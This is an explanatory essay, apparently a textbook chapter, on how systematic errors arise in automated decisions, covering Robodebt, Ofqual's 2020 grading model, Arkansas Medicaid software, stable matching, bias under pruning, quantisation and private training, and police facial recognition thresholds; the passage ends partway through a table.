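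A third remedy is to model the error and correct for it. With the right detection rates, dividing 6 per cent by 0.6 and 3 per cent by 0.3 gives 10 per cent in both cases. If an analyst instead believes the detection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, she gets 12 and 7.5 per cent. Her estimate of the ratio falls from 2 to 1.6, which is closer to the correct value of 1, but Northside still looks more dangerous than it is. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that police data alone can't correct the bias in violent arrests. One obstacle is that police data omit crimes nobody reports.

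*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) considers a more complex version, in which arrests depend on behaviour and neighbourhood but behaviour is unobserved. Bayesian models combine data with prior assumptions, so they can represent uncertainty about the detection rate instead of fixing it at one number. But when several explanations fit the records equally well, the prior assumptions determine how much weight each one gets.

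Modelling works best alongside a small independent sample. A hospital could take both kinds of oxygen reading from a few hundred patients, estimate the error by skin tone, and correct everyone else's readings. It would have to do this separately for each model of oximeter and for different oxygen levels, because the error varies with both. The correction would not remove the random scatter, so lowering the readings on dark skin would catch more dangerous cases but also cause more false alarms.

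## Faulty rules and program code

A system can err in one direction without learning anything from data. Suppose a council gives a free bus pass to everyone aged 65 or over. It can go wrong in at least three ways:

- An official writes the rule as "over 65", so people aged exactly 65 miss out. The rule misstates the policy.
- The official writes the rule correctly, but the programmer works out ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. Someone born in December 1961 gets a pass in January 2026, eleven months early. This is a coding error.
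- The rule and the program are both right, but the council's records give 1 January as the birthday of refugees who don't know their real one, so most of them get a pass early. The rule assumes accurate birth dates, and for these people the assumption fails.

In the earlier split of d(x), a coding error is part of the difference between actual and specified output, while a misstated rule or a failed assumption is part of the difference between specified and intended output. A programmer who checks the code only against the specification can therefore find the coding error, but not the misstated rule or the failed assumption.

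### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to the welfare agency, while the tax office has a figure for the whole year. In late 2014, officials at the Department of Human Services began designing a scheme to compare the two and recover overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights and looked for those in which this average exceeded the income she had reported. The department then asked her to explain the difference, and demanded money back if she couldn't show that her reports were right.

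Suppose someone earns $2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 16 fortnights of the year. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income. The tax office's record shows only her total of $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year.

| | 10 fortnights in work | 16 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
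| Actual earnings | $2,600 | $0 |
| Earnings the software assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Error | −$1,600 | +$1,000 |

Over the year the errors cancel out, since 10 × (−1,600) + 16 × 1,000 = 0. But she received no benefits during the 10 fortnights in work, so only the other 16 count, and she seems to have failed to report $16,000 in them. Under a simplified benefit of $600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, someone earning $1,000 would be due only $200. She therefore appears to have been overpaid by $400 in each of those 16 fortnights, or $6,400 in all, although she owes nothing.

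More generally, if someone earns a total of Y in equal amounts over *k* fortnights and claims benefits in the rest, then

income wrongly assumed = (26 − *k*) × Y ÷ 26

The error is zero only if she works all year. It nearly always disadvantages the recipient, because people claim benefits when they are earning less than usual. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis of government data by Peter Whiteford, who found that almost no recipients with income had completely stable earnings. Many were on benefits for only part of the year.

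Averaging was a faulty assumption that also misstated the law, and officials had been told so before the scheme began. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the account of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services stressed that the law was based on actual fortnightly earnings and warned that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser added that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

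The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. By the end of 2016 the press and public were criticising its accuracy. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that it was lawful. The government kept relying on averages alone until after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke social security law.

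By then, as Beach records, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government has since cancelled the debts based on averaging and refunded what it collected. A first settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved a second, of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Most people who repaid a debt can choose between a fixed A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's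 *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption. It referred no one for prosecution, because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal court.

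From 2013 to 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud, often with no human check. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, that the program spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would seem to have earned $500 in every week she claimed benefits. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made on its own and reversed 93 per cent of them.

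The law sometimes requires averaging. Suppose a benefit for carers stops in any week when they earn more than £150, but the law requires officials to average irregular pay. A carer who earns £100 one week and £180 the next averages £140 and keeps the benefit for both weeks. If officials judge each week separately, they will claim back the second week's payment. In November 2025, an independent review by Liz Sayce found that official British guidance on averaging carers' earnings had not reflected the law, and the government agreed to reassess past cases.

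### England's exam grades in 2020

The model that Ofqual used in place of the cancelled exams started from each school's past results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the example of a school with 35 pupils taking one A-level, the exam for school-leavers. Over the previous three years, 19.1 per cent of its pupils in that subject had got an A or better.

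The model adjusted this figure for the ability of the new pupils, as measured by their GCSEs, the exams they took at 16. National data suggested that 18.8 per cent of the school's earlier pupils, and 22.5 per cent of its current ones, would get at least an A. Only 89 per cent of the current pupils had usable GCSE records, so the model applied 89 per cent of the difference:

19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8) = 22.4%

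That is 7.8 pupils out of 35, which rounds to 8. Teachers had ranked their pupils, and the top eight got an A or A*. By the same method, about 3 per cent of the class should fail, so the pupil in 35th place failed. Ofqual then shifted the grade boundaries slightly to fit a national prediction.

Teachers had also estimated a grade for each pupil, but the model did not use those estimates for a class of this size. If no pupil had got an A* in three years and the new class had similar GCSE results, the model predicted no A*, however good the top pupil was. Ofqual had decided not to reflect trends in a school's results because it saw a risk of unfairness, so the model based grades at improving schools on their older, worse results. At the national level, the rule did roughly what ministers had asked for, but it relied on each pupil doing about as well as someone at the same rank in an earlier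 class.

The assumption is weakest in small classes. In a class of four, one unusually able pupil moves the share of As by 25 percentage points, and past results can't predict whether she will turn up. Ofqual therefore measured the size of a class by

*n* = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ *n*₁ + 0.5 ÷ *n*₂)

where *n*₁ is the number of pupils this year and *n*₂ the number in the past data. Where *n* was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Above 15, only the statistical prediction counted. In between, the two were blended in proportion. With 8 pupils this year and 24 in the past, *n* is 12, and the teachers' grades get a weight of (15 − 12) ÷ 10 = 0.3. If the teachers expected 80 per cent of the class to reach a B and the model predicted 50 per cent, the result would be 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59 per cent.

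This helped small classes because teachers graded generously. Their estimates would have given an A or better to 37.7 per cent of entries, compared with 25.2 per cent the year before. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of pupils with at least an A was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, the figures were 8 per cent and 0.5 points. Ofqual could have compensated by lowering grades in larger classes, but refused because those pupils would then have got worse grades than the statistics supported.

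The gains differed by type of school:

| Share of grades at A or above | 2019 | 2020 model | Rise in points | Rise relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 | 11% |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | 1.7 | 7% |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | 1.2 | 3% |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 | 1% |

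Private schools gained the most in percentage points, probably in part because they tend to teach in small groups. Relative to their 2019 results, though, comprehensives gained almost as much. Colleges gained very little on either measure, which fits the same explanation, since they usually teach large classes.

Ofqual abandoned the model's downgrades on 17 August 2020 because, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021*, the approach "did not command public confidence". The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* attributes the decision to "significant inconsistencies" in the results. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought a key cause of the public anger was a perception that the model disadvantaged poorer pupils, although the regulators' own analyses did not support that perception. The teachers' grades also had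 a systematic error, because almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would perform on a good day.

### The wrong code in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas began using software to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should get under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Now they filled in a long questionnaire, and the software sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours.

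Many people lost hours, and lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the case revealed two faults. The company that installed the software had used a version that did not account for diabetes problems. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The company's president accepted that the company had made the cerebral palsy error.

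Someone who read only the published method would not have found either fault, because the method did include these conditions. A nurse could not easily notice them either, because she saw only her own answers and the resulting number of hours. In 2018, a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the system because the state had not properly notified the public of the new rule, not because of the coding errors. Those errors might never have become public if the lawsuit hadn't forced the state to explain its calculations.

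### How the order of offers favours one side

A rule can also favour one side without containing any mistake. Each year the National Resident Matching Program assigns new American doctors to hospitals for training. Doctors and hospitals rank each other. The program then looks for a stable match, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 how to find a stable matching between two groups. Members of one group make offers to their first choices. Each member of the other group keeps the best offer received so far and rejects the rest. Whoever is rejected makes an offer to their next choice, until no one has an offer left to make.

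Take two doctors and two hospitals with one place each:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | City | Lakeside |
| Eli | Lakeside | City |
| City | Eli | Dana |
| Lakeside | Dana | Eli |

If the hospitals make the offers, City picks Eli and Lakeside picks Dana. Each doctor gets only one offer and takes it, so both hospitals get their first choice and both doctors their second. If the doctors make the offers, Dana goes to City and Eli to Lakeside, and the doctors get their first choices. Both matches are stable. When the hospitals make the offers, for example, Dana would rather be at City than Lakeside, but City already has Eli, whom it prefers.

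Gale and Shapley proved that, in the basic version of the problem, everyone on the side that makes the offers does at least as well as in any other stable match. The economist Alvin Roth later showed that the other side does no better than in any other stable match. For decades the residency program used a method equivalent to letting the hospitals make the offers. In 1998 it switched to a version that favours doctors, designed by Roth and Elliott Peranson. They compared the two methods on past data and found that only about one applicant in a thousand would have gone to a different hospital, so the old method's bias was very small. A programmer who tested only whether the match was stable would not have found this bias.

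### Why the error repeats

Suppose 200 clerks assess benefit claims and five of them wrongly average people's income. If they share the work equally, 2.5 per cent of part-year workers get a false debt, and a colleague who rechecks the case will probably put it right. Once the same rule is in a program, every part-year worker who can't disprove the average gets a false debt, and running the program again produces the same figure. In the earlier formula for squared error, the program's variance is zero and its whole error is d(x)².

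Asking people to correct the result catches some errors, but some people are less able to correct them than others. Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and someone without payslips from then could not easily prove what she had earned in a given fortnight. As with the American tax audits, failure to respond looked like evidence that the claim was right.

A repeated fault is easier to repair once someone has found it. The Australian government could cancel every debt based on averaging without deciding case by case whether an official had been careless. It could not undo what had already happened to people, which is why the individual assessments will take until 2028.

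### Tests for rules and code

The simplest test is for someone who knows the policy to calculate the right answers for a number of people by hand and check that the program gives the same ones. The choice of people matters because a faulty rule can be right in some cases. Robodebt's averaging rule gives the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but the wrong one for someone who worked for only ten fortnights. The tester also has to work from the law, because if she follows a specification that prescribes averaging, she will make the same error as the program.

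Worked examples need checking too. In Ofqual's example, the school has 89 past pupils in one table and 91 in another, and the share with at least an A changes from 19.1 to 19.7 per cent between steps. These slips happen not to change anyone's grade, because the predicted share of As is 22.7 per cent instead of 22.4, and both round to eight pupils. But a programmer who used the example to check her code might have spent a day looking for a fault in code that was correct.

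Boundary cases test the points where a rule changes. For the bus pass, these are the day before someone's 65th birthday, the birthday itself and the day after. For the exam model, they are classes just above and below the size limits. Ofqual considered switching abruptly from one method to the other, but saw that this would treat classes of almost the same size very differently. With a sudden switch at 15, the class in the earlier example would have had 80 per cent of its pupils at B or above if *n* was 14 and 50 per cent if it was 16. With the gradual change, the figures are 53 and 50 per cent.

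Unusual people are also boundary cases. Lecher reports that an assessor in Arkansas recorded no foot problems for one person because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally correct, but the questionnaire's designers had presumably not thought of this case.

Testers can also check relationships that should hold across the results, even if they don't know the correct answer in any individual case. For example, pupils who take both maths and further maths, a harder course, rarely do better in further maths. In 2019, 0.2 per cent of them did. Under the 2020 model, 3.1 per cent did, because further maths classes are often small and kept more of their teachers' generous grades.

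In parallel running, an organisation runs the new system alongside the old procedure for a while, compares the results case by case, and acts only on the old procedure's results. This can reveal all three kinds of fault, as long as the old procedure doesn't share them. A pilot is not enough by itself. Robodebt began with one, but a pilot that counts only debts raised and money collected will count false debts as successes. Someone also has to check a sample of the debts against people's payslips.

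Because the exams were cancelled, Ofqual tested its model by trying to predict the 2019 results. In 51 of the 55 A-levels it tested, the model came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90 per cent of pupils. That is a loose standard, since a pupil who needs an A for her university place could lose it by getting a B. Ofqual's check for unfairness on the 2019 data also left out the teachers' rankings, which were an essential part of the real process.

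The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the regulators had done little human checking of individual grades before publishing them, and had expected appeals to deal with any problems. It considered the complaints about grades far below teachers' estimates predictable. Ofqual could have listed these cases in advance. The model lowered about 25,000 A-level results, or 3.5 per cent, by two or more grades, and checking even a few hundred of them would have shown staff what kinds of pupil the model graded badly.

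Appeals can serve as a late form of parallel running. When an Australian tribunal rejected a debt because it was based on averaging, the government had a worked example of its rule failing. According to Beach, there were many such decisions, and the government continued the scheme despite them.

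## Training choices that raise errors for some cases

A developer can choose the right target, collect complete and accurate data, write correct code, and still produce a model that errs in one direction for some cases. Training minimises the average error, so the common cases mostly determine the result.

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how long each delivery will take. Houses make up 90 per cent of addresses and take 10 minutes. Flats make up the other 10 per cent and take 20 minutes, but the firm's records don't show which addresses are flats, so the model has to make one prediction *p* for everyone. Its average squared error is

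L(*p*) = 0.9 × (*p* − 10)² + 0.1 × (*p* − 20)²

which is smallest at *p* = 11. That is 1 minute too long for houses and 9 minutes too short for flats.

In training, each case moves the prediction *p* toward its recorded time *y* in proportion to its gradient, 2 × (*p* − *y*). When the prediction is 11 minutes, the gradient is 2 for a house and −18 for a flat. Each flat has nine times the effect of a house, but there are nine times as many houses, so the effects cancel and the prediction stays at 11. Moving it to 15 would cut the error for flats from 9 minutes to 5, but would raise the average squared error from 9 to 25.

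More data only brings the prediction closer to 11. With 100 past deliveries, the prediction usually varies by chance between 10.4 and 11.6, while with a million it is almost exactly 11. A different loss function can increase the error for flats, since the prediction that minimizes absolute error is 10.

### One formula for different groups

If the records do show which addresses are flats, the model can predict 10 and 20 without error. But a formula can also be too simple to use what the records contain. Suppose each extra kilogram adds nothing to the time at a house but 2 minutes at a flat, where the driver climbs stairs. The developer picks a formula that adds one amount for a flat and another for each kilogram, regardless of the address. If both kinds of address get the same mix of parcels, training sets the amount per kilogram to 0.2 minutes. For two parcels going to the same flat whose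 weights differ by 10 kilograms, the model predicts a difference of 2 minutes when the real difference is 20.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out mathematically when pooling groups widens the gap between them. They compare two ways of training:

amplification = gap in error under one pooled model ÷ gap in error under separate models

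In a simplified neural network, this ratio can exceed 1 even if the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading feature. The tests of this theory used artificial data and coloured pictures of digits, not a system in use.

The ratio can be above 1 even when pooling lowers errors for every group. For example, if separate models have errors of 10 and 12 for two groups and a pooled model has errors of 5 and 9, the gap doubles from 2 to 4.

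### Shrinking a model

Companies often shrink a model so that it costs less to run or fits on a phone. Pruning deletes many of the numbers inside it, and quantisation stores each number less precisely.

The early evidence comes from small image networks. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that full and pruned networks with similar overall accuracy behaved very differently on a small subset of images. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, then looked at whom this affects. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and deleted 95 per cent of the numbers. Accuracy fell only from 94.73 to 93.39 per cent, but the false positive rate rose by 49.5 per cent for men and 6.3 per cent for women. Applying the paper's percentage increases to its original error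 rates gives:

| | Men, full model | Men, pruned | Women, full model | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| False negative rate (blond people missed) | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Blond men made up 0.85 per cent of the training images and blond women 14 per cent. The 2020 paper concludes that pruning sacrifices rare cases to preserve overall performance, but its table only partly supports this. The false positive rate for men rose by half a percentage point from a very low base, while the share of blond women the network missed rose by nearly 8 points. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

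Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, attribute pruning's unequal effects on different groups to differences in the groups' gradients and in how close their cases lie to the decision boundary. For example, if pruning shifts scores by up to 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5, a case at 0.52 may flip but one at 0.9 will not. The share of decisions at risk is four times as high in a group with 20 per cent of its cases within 0.05 of the threshold as in a group with 5 per cent.

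By 2024, researchers were running similar tests on large language models, with mixed results, and broader studies of quantisation followed in 2025 and 2026. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) compressed four models in seven ways. In the text the models generated, stereotyping and unfair decisions tended to increase slightly, especially under strong compression, while toxic language decreased. In one test, a model is asked questions that the given text doesn't answer, and its score measures how far its replies follow stereotypes. Storing each number in 3 bits raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 3.8 to 13.0 but left Qwen2.5 14B's at 2.2. It also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 63.1 to 42.6 per cent, so a developer would have noticed the damage anyway.

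Milder compression can do harm that is harder to notice. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantised models with their originals, answer by answer. In one test, 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased although the overall score did not change significantly. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, which fits the explanation about the decision boundary. Within a single model, bias could rise by up to 18.6 per cent for some social groups and fall by 14.1 per cent for others. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

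The two studies disagree about groups, since Marcuzzi and colleagues found mostly similar effects across them. The choice of models and tests may explain the difference. Hua and colleagues found that shifts for particular groups varied unpredictably between model families. The 21 per cent figure comes from a test in which another AI model judged which answers were harmful, so some of the switches may be judging errors.

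Quantisation can also affect some languages more than others. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), it changed results less in English than in other languages on tests that require reasoning, but more in English than in French on a test that only compares the probabilities of sentences. A developer who checks a quantised model only in English could therefore miss changes that affect people using it in other languages.

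### Training that protects privacy

A model can memorise records from its training data, and differential privacy limits this. It requires that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from D′ is in S) + δ

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual method has two steps. It first clips each case's gradient to a maximum size, so that no record can pull too hard, and then adds random noise to the total.

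Clipping reduces the influence of the cases the model predicts worst. In the courier example, a limit of 2 cuts the pull of each flat from 18 to 2 and leaves the pull of each house at 2. The prediction then falls from 11 to 10.1, where the total pulls from flats and houses balance again, and the error for flats grows from 9 minutes to 9.9.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) ran the classic experiment in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cutting the number of eights in a collection of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97 per cent accuracy on eights and 99 per cent on twos, while private training reached 77 and 98 per cent. At the start of ordinary training, gradients averaged about 12 for the eights and less than 3 for the common digits, so clipping shrank the eights' gradients more. Clipping without noise still gave 93 per cent accuracy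 on eights, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, too few to outweigh the noise.

Later work suggests that group size alone does not explain which groups lose accuracy under differentially private training. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a case in which men lost more accuracy than women, even though the model trained without privacy had been less accurate for women. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) cites evidence that group size may not be the main factor.

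In tests on tables of personal data and on images, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found that tuning the settings for private training, instead of reusing those of an ordinary model, did not reliably remove the gap between groups. Some researchers had suggested that such tuning would mostly solve the problem. The result in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* also depended on the measure. On one set of income data, private training widened the gap in accuracy between men and women but not the gap in how well the model ranked them. Tuning also reduces privacy, because the choice of settings can reveal something about the data.

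There is little evidence on how differentially private training affects bias in large language models. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) studied VaultGemma-1B, which they describe as the only public language model trained privately from the start. Given pairs of sentences, VaultGemma rated the stereotyped one as more probable 58.0 per cent of the time, compared with 63.0 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size; 50 per cent would be neutral. When the models wrote text, VaultGemma was not consistently less biased. On multiple-choice questions and tables of personal data, the models mostly did little better than guessing, so those tests provide almost no evidence about bias. The ordinary models also differed from VaultGemma in size or design, so private training may not explain the 5-point difference.

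### Shortcuts and amplification

A model amplifies an imbalance when its predictions are more lopsided than the data. For example, if 80 per cent of the people cooking in a set of photographs are women, a model that labels 90 per cent of the cooks as women amplifies the imbalance. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term to *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), which found that models trained to recognise situations in a gender-biased collection of images amplified the bias.

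Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created an artificial imbalance to see where amplification comes from. They randomly divided the categories of an image collection into "positive" and "negative", then inverted 20 per cent of the positive images and 80 per cent of the negative ones. Inversion has nothing to do with what an image shows, but a network can easily detect it.

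A network that uses only inversion to classify these images gets 80 per cent of them right, but it labels every non-inverted image positive when only 80 per cent of them are. As long as the network can't recognise the objects, this is the most accurate way to label each image, so its predictions exaggerate the correlation in the data.

During training, the networks quickly became accurate on images that fitted the shortcut but at first did very badly on the rest. Amplification was strongest early on and fell as they learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the two tasks, so that inversion was the answer and the object the misleading clue, the networks dampened the imbalance at first. In a third experiment, the researchers blended two pictures and varied which was more visible. Amplification grew as the misleading picture became clearer than the relevant one.

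Developers often stop training early to save computing time or to keep a model from memorising its data. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, stopping early would have left the networks relying on the shortcut, yet Subramonian and colleagues found that it can reduce amplification. The results are compatible. Subramonian and colleagues studied groups whose differences offered no shortcut, and they measured gaps in error, while Hall and colleagues measured how often the networks gave each answer. Developers therefore can't assume that either a short or a long training run is safer.

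Amplification also varied with network size. It was high in networks too small to learn much beyond the shortcut, lower in medium-sized ones, and higher again in the largest. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) identifies another cause in simpler models, which tend to give weak clues too much weight when training data are scarce.

Removing amplification leaves the original imbalance in place. If a bank approved far fewer women than equally reliable men, a model that exactly reproduces the bank's approval rates has zero amplification.

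### Equally accurate models, different answers

Two models can each be right about 80 of 100 people and still disagree about as many as 40 of them, if they make their 20 mistakes on different people. Small chance differences, such as which past cases were in the training data, can determine which model a developer ends up with.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on random resamples of the data behind COMPAS, the Florida risk tool. For one defendant, all 100 gave the same prediction. For another, they split evenly. The paper measures this with self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random agree about a person:

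self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B × (B − 1))

where B₀ of the B models answer "no" and B₁ answer "yes". If 100 models split 80 to 20, it is 1 − 3,200 ÷ 9,900 = 0.68. With a more flexible type of model, about half the people in the COMPAS data scored below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was effectively a coin toss.

As with rare groups, the one model an operator puts into use then repeats its chance errors.

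The same variation can look like unfairness between groups. One model may by chance make more errors on black defendants and the next more on white defendants, so a researcher who tests only a few may report a large gap that another run would not reproduce. Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models and found that results on most standard fairness datasets were close to fair. For the simplest type of model on the COMPAS data, the false positive rate averaged 14.7 per cent for non-white defendants and 12.6 per cent for white defendants, a gap of 2.1 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1.8.

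They also combined models by vote and withheld a prediction when too few agreed. This lowered error rates, partly because it set aside the hardest cases. On one set of income data, the error rate among the people set aside was close to 40 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for single models overall. With the flexible models on COMPAS, the rule would set aside almost half of all defendants, whose cases someone would still have to decide.

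Variance explained only some of the differences in error between groups. In the income data, the models missed high earners more often among men than among women, by 6.3 percentage points on average, and voting with abstention narrowed the gap only to 4.1. In New York mortgage data, the same method lowered errors for both Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants, but the gap between them grew from 0.7 to 1.1 points. Two groups can also have equal error rates against the recorded labels even if the labels themselves are biased, as arrest records can be.

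### Remedies and levelling down

One remedy is to change what training minimises, from the average error to the error of the worst-off group:

choose the model *f* for which the largest group error is smallest

For the courier, this gives a prediction of 15 minutes, which is off by 5 minutes for both kinds of address. The predictions get worse for houses and better for the other addresses, and the firm has to decide whether that tradeoff is worth it.

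Separate models avoid this conflict, but each has less data. Suppose deliveries take 10 minutes on average to houses and 12 to flats, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes for both, and flats again make up a tenth of the records. The pooled average is about 10.2. With 5 flats on record, the expected squared error for flats is 5.2 using the pooled average and 20 using the average of those 5 flats alone. With 50 flats, the expected squared errors are 3.4 and 2, so the separate average is better. A developer can also keep one model and let only some parts differ between groups, such as the minutes per kilogram.

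A third option is to train several models, keep those that are about equally accurate overall, and use the one with the lowest error rate for the worst-off group. This reduces overall accuracy only slightly, but a model can come out best by chance. Suppose ten models all have a true error rate of 24 per cent for a group and make their mistakes independently. If the developer tests them on 50 people from that group, the lowest measured error rate will typically be about 15 per cent. A second test of that model on different people from the group would typically give a rate closer to 24 per cent.

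Other methods add a penalty during training if groups have unequal error rates. They can equalise the rates by making everyone worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. For example, a model's accuracy might fall from 95 to 80 per cent for one group and from 85 to 80 per cent for the other.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on photographs of celebrities. They found that the methods narrowed the gap between the better-served and worse-served groups, as intended, but lowered accuracy for both. This happens because large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so neither group has much training error to balance. The gap appears only on new images, and making predictions worse for everyone is an easy way to narrow it.

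Zietlow and colleagues instead generated extra training images for whichever group the model classified least accurately on held-out data. With four groups, defined by sex and by the correct answer, accuracy for the worst group rose from 61.74 to 68.06 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 87.37 to 85.77. When the extra images weren't aimed at a particular group, accuracy for the worst group rose only to 61.84. They therefore recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst group, because the gap between groups can also shrink when accuracy falls for the better-served ones.

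Remedies for the errors caused by pruning and private training have limits. *Balancing Act* (2023) caps how much accuracy each group can lose to pruning, which worked reliably on the training data but less well on new cases. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) narrows the gap that private training creates by sampling some cases more often, but this lowers accuracy on celebrity photographs by about 8 points.

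### Do good data make the problem go away?

If the courier records which addresses are flats, ordinary training solves the original problem without any special method. Several experiments are consistent with this. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took models already trained on other images and trained them privately on medical scans. The gaps between demographic groups were no larger than in ordinary models. Hall and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification.

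Good data have to contain enough of each kind of case and the features that distinguish them, and the model has to be flexible enough to use those features. Even with a million deliveries, estimates for flats are still 9 minutes off if the data omit the type of address. Having groups of equal size isn't enough either, because pooling them can in theory still widen a gap between them.

Berrada and colleagues' finding covers models that started with good general image features, and Demelius and colleagues still found gaps in smaller models trained from scratch. Quantisation can later undo a good result, usually after the developer has trained and tested the original model. Better data may leave fewer cases near the decision boundary, but the developer has to retest the compressed model group by group to see which answers have changed.

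## Thresholds, human review and changing conditions

A finished model only returns a score. An operator still has to choose the threshold for acting on it, and staff have to decide whether to believe it. The cases may also change after testing ends. Each of these can turn a usable score into a wrong decision.

### Matching faces in the Police National Database

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, they can compare it with about 19 million photographs of people they have arrested. Forces run some 25,000 such searches of the Police National Database each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, made by Cognitec, scores how similar each photograph is to the picture and can limit the results to photographs that score above a threshold.

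The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The database also held a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

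With no threshold, the right photograph ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns someone, even when the person searched for isn't in the database. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also some true ones. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned anybody.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
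|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
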